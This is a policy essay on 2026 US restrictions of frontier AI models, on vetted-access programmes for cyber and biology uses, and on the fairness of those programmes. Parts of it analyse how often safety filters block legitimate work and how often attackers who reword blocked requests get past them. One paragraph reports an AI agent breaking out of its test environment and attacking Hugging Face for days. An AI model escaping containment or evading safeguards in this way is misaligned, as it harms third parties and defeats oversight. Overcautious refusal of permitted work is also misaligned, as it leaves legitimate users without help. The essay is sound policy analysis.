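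The government could reply that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, because users can train a copy on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code that programmers wrote, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. If the possibility of copying doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

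Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers qualify as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks, which export rules cover. But the order named the two models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law does not already cover it.

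He called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the order. Harvard Law Review's judgement is better informed because it analysed the published text, and it found the legal backing novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

Export controls were also poorly suited to restricting a model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as stocks of serial-numbered goods that inspectors can trace. Anthropic had no equivalent way to trace who was using Fable 5, so it could obey the order quickly only by cutting off everyone's access.

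### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could offer it without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the list included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Because the approval covered whole organisations, nobody had to check each user's nationality.

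The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the payment company's programmers got back a slightly worse tool than they had lost.

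Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic's commitments as its reason for lifting the controls, and that it kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

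After 30 June, the government's legal order no longer applied and Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 to anyone without a licence. Yet Anthropic kept access restricted, and wrote that day that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to the rest of Glasswing's members, in the United States and abroad. It had just had two products shut down in an afternoon, so it had good reason to ask the government first even when no law required it to.

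### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos 5. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) disclosed the government's request and said OpenAI had told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI also objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

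OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that the government had approved the first customers, and that in practice the company shared names and the government gave feedback (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

Other details come from unnamed sources. The Information relied on two people familiar with what Altman had told OpenAI's staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* repeats a detail from Altman's memo, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". In Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), an unnamed source says the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The source also says Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to have tested and approved the model.

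On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for general release, and a White House official denied it. The official told Axios that no permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The June executive order does forbid compulsory licensing, as the official pointed out. But OpenAI published its objection to the process and still went along with it, two weeks after Anthropic had refused an informal request and received a binding one. OpenAI may have had little practical choice, even if its consent was legally voluntary.

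GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, was a serious advance in hacking ability. OpenAI reports that on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and the building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI used the preview to continue testing the safeguards with outside experts. It says it released the model in phases partly because it was uncertain about the model, so it might have held Sol back for some days even without the government's request.

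About 20 organisations had access at the start, and OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* says that only organisations with an OpenAI account representative could take part, and that the models weren't available in ChatGPT. The small payment company could have afforded Sol but had no way to apply for access. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, less than a quarter of what Mythos Preview cost after partners had used up their credits.

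From 26 June until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, organisations needed the government's approval to use the newest top model from either company. Five days is too short for anyone to lose a market. The first GPT-5.6 customers probably also gained only a small lead before OpenAI put the model on general release on 9 July. Repeating the process for every new model would matter more, because the same approved firms could be two weeks ahead each time.

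### From approval to political power

Suppose the payment company needs Washington's approval to use the next strong model, and its owner has publicly criticised the president. An official could punish him just by leaving the request unanswered for two months. The owner can't prove that politics caused the delay, because nobody has published the criteria or the list of approved firms. Other owners notice and keep quiet. Officials can therefore influence what people say even if they rarely abuse the power.

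People fear favouritism towards political allies, but so far none of the reporting on the two lists names a company that was given or denied access because of its politics. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders don't know who was on the lists. The critics whom Roytburg and Nolan describe object to the lack of published criteria and of any appeal. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

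Large companies have a documented advantage over small ones in knowing the government's rules. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading firms to settle the voluntary scheme. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to it and that the administration does not plan to publish it. Outsiders don't know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or who the trusted partners are. A small developer may find it hard to plan a release without seeing the rules its largest competitors have read.

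The evidence of pressure on critics is better, though most of it comes from an earlier dispute. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop restrictions on how the military could use its models. Civil liberties lawyers at EFF say the company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* recounts what followed. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software and called the company "radical left", and Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term the government normally reserves for hostile foreign entities. On 26 March a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban, finding that the record supported an inference of illegal retaliation. The legal fight continued, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) described the label as still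 in force in mid-June.

EFF believes the June order continued this campaign. Hegseth welcomed the order, saying it showed that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. But less than two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and Commerce lifted the order on Anthropic within three weeks, when a government seeking revenge could have left it in place. The history makes it reasonable to suspect revenge, but it doesn't prove why Lutnick signed the order.

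Kessler also made a general threat on the record. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

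Another worry is that officials will use a model before the public can. This has partly happened. Federal agencies were among the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the voluntary scheme gives the government new models before release, for the stated purpose of testing. *Cut Off*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes how intelligence agencies could exploit early access. These agencies collect software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. An agency with early access to a strong model could learn which of these flaws the model would expose, then use them before anyone issued a patch.

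Leicht presents this as an incentive and doesn't claim that any agency has done it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the August scheme will keep models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. The logs will discourage private misuse by an employee, but they will do less against an agency whose leaders want the model for surveillance, unless someone outside the agency also reads them. Forethought's warning about exclusive access to the means of a coup applies to officials as much as to company executives.

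Officials may soon have a permanent role in choosing customers. In July, CNBC reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a new programme called Gold Eagle would decide which partners get new models. Gold Eagle would cover the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House again says that participation is voluntary.

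### Why a government might judge better than a company

There is also a case against letting companies decide alone. A company earns money from every customer it admits, while most of the damage from a successful attack falls on people who never bought the model. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Sacks made a similar complaint when he accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

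Governments also know things that companies don't, such as which military systems are still unprotected and what foreign spies are trying to steal. They sometimes have to act on that knowledge before the facts are certain. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case for stopping access first and judging the technical details afterwards. If officials thought foreign attackers might already be using the jailbreak, waiting a month for proof could have allowed irreversible harm, such as the theft of medical records, whereas a suspension could be lifted later.

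Another argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove it, but they can't remove the head of Anthropic or OpenAI. Shevlane made a similar point when he proposed that governments or independent bodies should set the rules for access. Anthropic accepts much of this. Even in its protest against the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it uses a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

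The democratic argument is strong for a law that legislators debate in public but much weaker for a private letter, because voters can't judge a decision whose reasons and beneficiaries they don't know. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. The June order therefore had fewer checks inside the government than an ordinary licence decision. It also affected foreigners, who can't vote in American elections.

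An elected government can judge better than an AI developer how much risk a country should accept, but not necessarily whether a particular jailbreak is dangerous. It is worse at judging which companies deserve a commercial advantage, because it may want their support. This suggests giving officials the power to block a dangerous release but keeping them out of choosing individual customers as far as possible.

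### Access for countries outside the United States

The order of 12 June did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, so its terms applied equally to a British bank, a Japanese hospital and a Russian intelligence officer. It even covered Britain's AISI, which had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. Axios reported that losing the models hindered the cyber defences of American allies around the world.

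As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of organisations in the United States. Glasswing's international members were still waiting, even though Anthropic had already vetted them. A foreign electricity company could therefore meet all of Anthropic's security requirements and still lack access to the model because of where it was based.

AISI has been the best-placed foreign body, because its testing gave it early access to both Mythos Preview and Fable 5. That access helps the British government understand the danger, but it doesn't give British banks a tool for checking their own networks.

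Countries without a frontier developer have few alternatives. A column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard notes that France's Mistral, the leading European company, has fallen far behind. Indian firms also depend on American models. Anthropic has announced that the Indian technology company Tata Consultancy Services will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. The June order did not cover older Claude models, but a broader order could interrupt work in all 56 countries within hours.

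*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) describes how the order also conflicted with American trade policy. Under a programme that Trump created in July 2025, the government helps companies sell complete AI systems, including the models, to allies. A foreign ministry that buys such a system now has to consider whether the US government will switch part of it off.

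Leicht saw this danger before the June order. He expects three pressures to make access to the best models scarce for everyone outside a small American circle. The first is security, including the fear that foreign rivals will distil American models. The second is a shortage of computing power. Selling one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could be serving someone else, so a foreign customer has less bargaining power than a software buyer. The third is politics. Leicht thinks that once the US government controls access, it will eventually use that control to win unrelated disputes, for example over trade.

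Leicht describes how a future model might spread if all three pressures continue. American security agencies would get it first, followed by trusted defenders, most of them American, and then firms that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get a limited version some months later, and could use the model freely only once its successor had begun the same staged release. Leicht fears that the countries that get access last would become poorer and less safe, and that the resulting shifts in power could destabilise democracies.

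The events of June partly support his account. The government claimed the power he described, and American organisations got access first. But the delays lasted weeks rather than months, and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 then became available abroad. American officials and companies also have reasons to keep exporting. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that even Sacks, who defended the order against Anthropic, warned later that month that restricting access could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

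Prices also fell faster than Leicht suggests. He accepts that Mythos-level skill might be very cheap a year later, but says this won't help a country that needs the best model of the day. Sol arrived less than three months after Mythos Preview was announced. It needed a third as many output tokens to match Mythos Preview on OpenAI's exploit test, and each token was about a quarter of the price, so matching it would cost roughly a twelfth as much in output tokens. Prices aren't the same as computing costs, and this is a single test, run by the seller. Still, a country could cope with a three-month wait much more easily than a year-long one.

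How much a delay hurts depends on who else has the model. A hospital in Lyon isn't much less safe with the previous model if criminals are also waiting for the new one. But a French software company falls further behind each week that its American rival has the new model and it doesn't. Leicht's concern is therefore strongest for business competition and for defence against a government that has the model early.

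His main remedy is for allied countries to offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contract guaranteeing permanent access to the companies' best models. If a company breaks the contract, the country cuts the power and the company loses its investment. This gives the company a strong reason to lobby against any US restriction that would force it to break the contract.

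This would give allies some leverage, but no contract lets a company ignore an American order. Anthropic cut off its foreign customers within hours even though it had a lot of revenue to lose. The bargain might shorten a restriction but not prevent it. It would also favour countries with spare energy and money, so a poorer country would need help from a group of allies to get the same terms. Leicht's other suggestions, such as stronger security at foreign data centres and better defences against attack, would remove some of the genuine reasons for restriction and are worth adopting whatever the US government decides.

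In early August, it was still unsettled whether allies would get guaranteed access, and Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the new scheme.

### Limits on the power to restrict

Congress could let the government block dangerous models while making that power harder to abuse. It could start by writing into law a test for when officials may block a model. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to set meaningful standards if Washington wants to control whether models are available. The House's remote access bill would settle whether export law applies, but officials would also need to know when they may use that law.

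A useful test would compare the model with what attackers can already get. Anthropic proposes judging a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first point because even Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. Under such a test, the government would have had to answer that claim before suspending Fable 5 for long. However, Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Congress shouldn't let the companies write the test that determines whether their own products stay on sale. Amodei himself has suggested relying on third-party assessments.

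The easiest safeguard would be for the government to give its reasons in writing. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A company can't fix a fault quickly if it has to guess what it is. Officials could send secret details to the company and a judge, and publish a short summary. They could also publish the names of approved organisations after a few months, so that journalists could check for favouritism. Some defenders might prefer to stay anonymous, but Anthropic named Glasswing's launch partners on the first day.

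An expiry date would end a restriction unless officials produced new evidence for it. A 30-day limit would not have affected Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, which both came back sooner. It would matter more for the arrangements that remained, such as the restricted list for Mythos 5 and the power to reimpose controls when circumstances change. Officials might renew restrictions out of habit, so each renewal should require a new decision by someone who didn't make the first one.

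Courts can act fast enough to be useful. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's sanctions on 9 March and won a temporary block 17 days later; Fable 5 was unavailable for about as long. A law could require a hearing within a week. Judges know little about jailbreaks and tend to defer to the government on national security. They can still check whether officials followed the legal test and whether politics influenced the decision, but only if the officials give written reasons.

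Congress acts more slowly than the executive branch. Six days after the order, Rep. Liccardo's office published a letter asking Lutnick about this new use of export law, and Kessler answered questions at a hearing in July, when Fable 5 was already available again. Congress can't supervise each release, but it could require officials to report every restriction to a committee within days. Members of both parties at the July hearing questioned how Kessler's bureau uses its powers, which suggests some support for clearer rules.

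Guaranteed access for allied safety institutes would let allied governments check American orders independently. If AISI had kept Fable 5 during the suspension, it could have tested Amazon's technique and told the British government whether the order made sense. An administration would also find it harder to manipulate an assessment made outside Washington. The added risk is small, since only a few institutes with trained staff and secure computers would have the model, and AISI had already tested it. Allied governments would still have to negotiate commercial access for their businesses separately.

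Written reasons and access for allied institutes could begin under the present voluntary scheme, without waiting for Congress. Neither would have stopped the government from acting on 12 June. They would have helped Anthropic fix a real problem sooner, or helped others show that the problem was minor.

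## Vetted access to cyber and biology capabilities

The April and June restrictions kept whole models from people who mostly wanted them for ordinary work. A developer can instead give everyone the model and restrict only the capabilities that could cause serious damage. General users get a version with strong safeguards, and approved users get one that refuses less. This suits the small payment company, which only wants to write software, but it suits the hospital's technician less well, because checking a network for weaknesses looks much like preparing to attack it.

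OpenAI began piloting this design in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request someone could make either to repair the code or to attack it. The company expanded the programme in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

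### From a request to a refusal

Suppose the technician pastes the hospital's login settings into Fable 5 and asks whether an outsider could get past them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers first check the request for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to distil the model or build cutting-edge AI. If they flag nothing, Fable 5 answers. Otherwise, depending on the settings, it either refuses or passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, in which case the technician sees a message about the switch.

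Handing a technician's request to Opus 4.8 hurts the technician less than refusing it. Opus 4.8 can probably spot an insecure login setting, since Anthropic says the model found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the tests that followed Amazon's warning. It will be less help with a harder problem, such as a weakness that appears only when three old systems interact.

OpenAI's models have two layers of protection. The model may decline a request, and a separate system can block it, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. Approved users get fewer refusals, but only once they switch on the programme, which is off by default in OpenAI's coding app. Even then, OpenAI blocks requests that look offensive or too ambiguous.

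### From an application to an approval

An individual who wants fewer refusals from OpenAI must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The applicant sets up two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key, and gives up password login. The applicant then goes through an identity check. In April, this check used a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed (Willison, 2026). OpenAI reviews the application afterward, but it warns that completing every step does not guarantee approval.

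An organisation applies through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security skills, its planned work and the accounts it will use. After approval, an account owner must still enable access for particular staff or projects. A bank with a security department can do all this easily. A hospital with two IT staff could also manage it, but they would have to know that the programme exists and find the time.

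A rejected individual has little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has also apologized for a technical error that removed some people's access, and it says they had to reapply under its current rules. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, includes one user's unverified report of losing access after more than a month, reapplying as told and then being ineligible.

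### Four versions of the design

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to expand its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Most would get fewer refusals from the ordinary models. GPT-5.4-Cyber itself went first to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers who had gone through further vetting.

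OpenAI has since replaced that model and split the programme into two levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval beyond Red.

GPT-Rosalind, announced on 16 April, applies the design to biology. It helps scientists analyse genes and proteins, plan experiments and look for drug targets. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). To get access, an organisation has to show that its research benefits the public, that it has controls against misuse by its own staff, and that its systems are secure. OpenAI's *Request access* form also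 asks for a named person accountable for safety. A five-person laboratory may have to create that role, which a drug company already has.

At first, only businesses in the United States could apply for access to GPT‑Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide could get access from 11 September, so foreign companies waited about five months. Academic scientists abroad are still at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a plan that gives academic laboratories free seats, but only at American universities. Academic laboratories elsewhere, such as one in Nairobi, have to apply through an organisation with a business contract.

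It is hard to say how much scientists without access lost in those five months. GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 kinds of task in a test of laboratory research skills, so a scientist using the public model lost nothing on the other five. OpenAI also gave everyone a free add-on that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. In a harder test with unpublished RNA sequences, the best of ten GPT-Rosalind attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what the sequences do. OpenAI reports no score for GPT-5.4 on that test, so the result doesn't show how much the excluded scientists missed.

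Anthropic went furthest towards offering a single model under two sets of rules. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and VKTR calls access control the key difference between them. Anthropic planned to give Mythos 5 to some life scientists as well as the members of Project Glasswing. Since October, security teams have also been able to apply for cyber access.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a very strong model sold to the general public with its most dangerous uses restricted. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By the end of November, ordinary customers could use it with standard safeguards. Only organisations with Red approval, and users with Blue approval within those organisations, could get fewer refusals. The table shows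 the arrangements at that time, with prices from OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card*.

| Model | Who can get the less restricted version | Countries | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors to GPT-5.4-Cyber | Organisations with Red approval; GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval | Daybreak is missing from some regions | GPT-5.6 Cyber $12.50 / $75; GPT-6 Cyber $20 / $100 |
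| GPT-Rosalind | Research organisations that pass a safety review | Worldwide; free academic plan in the US only | GPT-5.5 version $5 / $25; GPT-6 version $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing members and security teams that Anthropic approves | Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June | Fable 5, the public version, $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations with Red approval | Daybreak is missing from some regions | Standard rate $10 / $50 |

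A security team that put in 10 million tokens of code and got 1 million back would pay $200 for GPT-5.6 Cyber and $60 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the same generation. GPT-6 Cyber would cost $300. A small organisation could afford occasional checks at these prices but not continuous ones, so getting approved for access is still the bigger obstacle.

The levels also put freelance security researchers at a disadvantage to large firms. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI requires Red approval to reduce them on its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, and on Astra. Freelancers normally cannot apply for Red, so they can use either the newest models with standard safeguards or an older one that refuses less. Their competitors at approved companies can use the newest models with fewer refusals. OpenAI wrote in November that it was working on reducing refusals on Astra for Blue users,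 which would narrow this gap.

### Who bears the false alarms

In a hypothetical example, users send a model 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and, by mistake, 10% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 95 malicious requests and 990 legitimate ones. More than nine out of ten blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter classifies most requests correctly, because legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones.

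Suppose the developer approves large security teams that send 80% of the legitimate requests, and lets them skip the filter. Only 1,980 legitimate requests still go through it, so the number of false alarms falls from 990 to 198. The filter still blocks one in ten legitimate requests from everyone else, such as students, freelancers, hospital technicians and researchers in countries where the programme doesn't operate. The customers with the most influence no longer have a reason to complain about it.

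The filter may also stop fewer than 95% of attackers, because they can reword a blocked request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need to detect repeated attempts and suspend the account, but they may also suspend the technician who rewords an innocent question several times.

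Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but we can infer little from an average across all customers about the people whom the safeguards affect most. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions concerned security or biology and the filter interrupted 45 of them, the overall rate would be 4.5%. While a bakery owner would never notice the filter, a biologist would find the model almost useless for her job.

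The evidence of false alarms is mostly anecdotal. Armen Berjikly reports in *Superintelligence, Sold Separately* that blocks interrupted his fairly typical work several times on his first day with Fable 5. Axios reported in August that many cyber defenders had encountered high refusal rates across frontier models. Pravin Kaushal, a columnist for The Wire in India, quotes Anthropic's own documentation, which said Fable 5 was "not recommended for professional biology research and drug development at this time." This is stronger evidence than one user's experience because the company itself was warning a whole profession.

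Kaushal also points to a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rival of Anthropic was testing an AI agent, which broke out of its test environment and took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face over several days. Hugging Face defended itself with an open model. Kaushal concludes that safeguards hold back defenders while attackers face none.

Kaushal's conclusion goes too far, because a criminal who uses Fable 5 faces the same classifiers as everyone else. He also doesn't establish that Hugging Face chose the open model because a commercial one had refused to help. But a company under attack cannot wait for someone to review its application for access, so defenders need either approval before an emergency or a tool that doesn't require approval.

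### What approval is worth

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Axios leaves open whether approved companies will build products that others can't match. The lobbying shows that companies expect access to be valuable, but lost sales among companies without access would be stronger evidence that it is.

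A company with Daybreak access may use it only for its own security and cannot build it into anything it sells. A security firm that wants to offer these abilities to customers has to join a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI lets approved firms put them into products or use them on a client's behalf. If two firms sell network checks to hospitals and only one becomes a partner, the other cannot use these abilities in the checks it sells, even if it has Daybreak access.

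OpenAI also sells its own tools for finding and repairing software flaws, so it decides whether its competitors get access, after asking them what security work they plan to do. There is no evidence that it has misused this information or rejected a competitor for commercial reasons. But a competitor would have trouble finding out, because OpenAI doesn't have to explain a refusal.

### Why developers start strict

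Developers have reason to start with strict filters, because they can loosen a filter later but can't undo an attack or an outbreak. Axios reports that Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, called Fable 5's launch settings deliberately conservative and accepted that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model. The same caution explains why OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber more tightly than access to GPT-5.4. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less, so it had to screen users to prevent some of the misuse that refusals had prevented before.

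Strict filters can also let a company release a model sooner, as they probably did with Fable 5. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly said of GPT-Rosalind that vetting lets the company offer stronger systems to verified users sooner (TIME, published in Bulgarian by Vesti.bg).

The case for caution is easier to test in cybersecurity than in biology. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told TIME that testers can check whether a model breaks into existing systems. Making a biological weapon takes many slow steps outside the computer, so it is less clear that a public release of GPT-Rosalind would have caused any harm. Steph Batalis, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added that people are known to carry out cyberattacks, while there is much less data on biological misuse.

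The biological danger may be large even though the evidence is limited, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Diggans finds it frustrating that chatbots refuse questions about which mutations help COVID spread, but still thinks the refusals are right. The uncertainty does justify a narrower filter, one that is stricter with questions about making a virus more contagious than with questions about school biology. A filter that treats them alike blocks harmless questions with little benefit.

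### Making the vetting fairer

OpenAI has promised "clear, objective criteria" for access and said it doesn't want to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Its published criteria fall short of that. One is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which favours a company like CrowdStrike over a rural hospital. For defensive work, it would be fairer to verify applicants' identity, their authority over the systems they want to check, and their ability to keep their accounts secure. Publishing these criteria would help attackers very little, because it is hard to fake control of a hospital's network, and the developer could keep its fraud-detection methods secret.

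Developers should also publish how often their filters block legitimate work. Kaushal proposes that India's AI Safety Institute audit these rates and that the government buy only from companies that disclose them. The figures would need to cover security and biology separately, since an average across all sessions hides how often legitimate work is blocked in those fields. Companies could give auditors a sample of blocked requests with the users' names removed. The auditors would sometimes disagree about what counts as legitimate, but even a rough figure would be better than "fewer than 5% of sessions".

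A deadline and an appeal would take some staff time and help small applicants most, because a large company can already call its account manager. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak sets no time limit for a decision. Ten working days seems reasonable for Blue, with a longer period for the specialised models. A rejected applicant should get a broad reason, such as "we could not confirm your employer", and a review by someone who did not make the first decision. If the developer removes a user's access by mistake, it should restore access before rechecking the user, which carries little risk because it had already approved that person.

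Appeals matter even more where a whole project depends on access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a separate programme that covers its general models, lets the company suspend a customer at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. OpenAI needs to be able to stop a suspected weapons project within minutes, but it can do that without leaving an innocent laboratory suspended for months without a hearing.

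An independent body could remove the conflict of interest that arises when a developer vets its competitors, and could save time, since one approval might be valid at several companies. Another reason for such a body is that legitimate researchers are harder to define outside American institutions, as Batalis notes. A Kenyan science agency is more likely than an OpenAI reviewer in San Francisco to know which Kenyan laboratories are real.

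If a single body certified applicants, one mistaken rejection would shut an applicant out everywhere, and a government could use the body to punish its critics. Several certifying bodies would be safer. Developers would accept a certificate from any of them unless they had specific evidence of abuse, and could still suspend a user immediately. These bodies would take time to set up, so published criteria and appeals should come first.

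Reserved places would help organisations that a fair process still misses. OpenAI has started by offering funding. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* says the scheme will start in the United States and then extend to partner countries, and that about 2,000 approved organisations already use Daybreak. Even if only 200,000 organisations needed such tools, which is near the low end of what Anthropic expects, Daybreak would have reached 1% of them. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also offers subsidies to critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, but guarantees neither funding nor model access.

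Credits are of little use to a hospital with nobody to run the tool. OpenAI's partner programme suggests a better method, because it lets a trained security team do the work and give the client only the result. A developer could reserve places for teams that serve groups of small hospitals, and for national cyber-response teams in poorer countries. One vetted team might protect 30 hospitals, and criminals would have fewer logins to steal than if each hospital had its own. The hospitals would depend on the team's priorities, but that is better than having nobody check their systems.

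Competition law offers limited help to a security firm that is denied access to a model. American companies may generally choose their customers, and the Supreme Court's Trinko decision of 2004 made it hard to force even a monopolist to help its rivals. European law is stricter with dominant companies. Under the Bronner test of 1998, such a company may have to supply a competitor if its product is indispensable, refusing would eliminate that competitor from the market, and it has no objective justification for refusing. A rejected security firm would struggle to meet each condition, because it could often buy a similar model from another developer and the company that refused would cite safety as its justification.

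Regulators could make more progress by targeting specific abuses. They could forbid a developer from promising one security vendor exclusive access, and require it to apply the same published criteria to competitors as to its other customers. They could also bar the developer from sharing what applicants reveal about their plans with its own product teams. These rules would not interfere with safety decisions, but they would make it harder for a developer to pass off a commercial decision as one. They would also let regulators question what Besanson calls "partner exclusivity", the share of customers who cannot get the stronger model.

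### Sorting whole models into tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a more general system with three tiers, run by national AI safety institutes and an international standards body. Tier 1 is for learning and includes weaker models that anyone may use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and business, with identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. Tier 3 contains frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use, for approved purposes and with full records.

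The assessor rates a model from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it, and its intended use together with its safety record. The highest rating determines the tier, so a system rated 2, 1, 3 and 2 belongs in Tier 3. This rule stops a developer from getting a dangerous model into a lower tier by calling it educational.

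The rule fits badly with the design Anthropic and OpenAI chose. Fable 5 was a frontier model when it came out, so its capability alone would put it in Tier 3. The payment company would then need approval to use it for ordinary programming. Good safeguards could ease the conditions within Tier 3 but could not move the model to a lower tier. Splitting Fable 5 from Mythos 5 gives more people access, because restrictions depend on which uses are dangerous instead of on one rating for the whole model.

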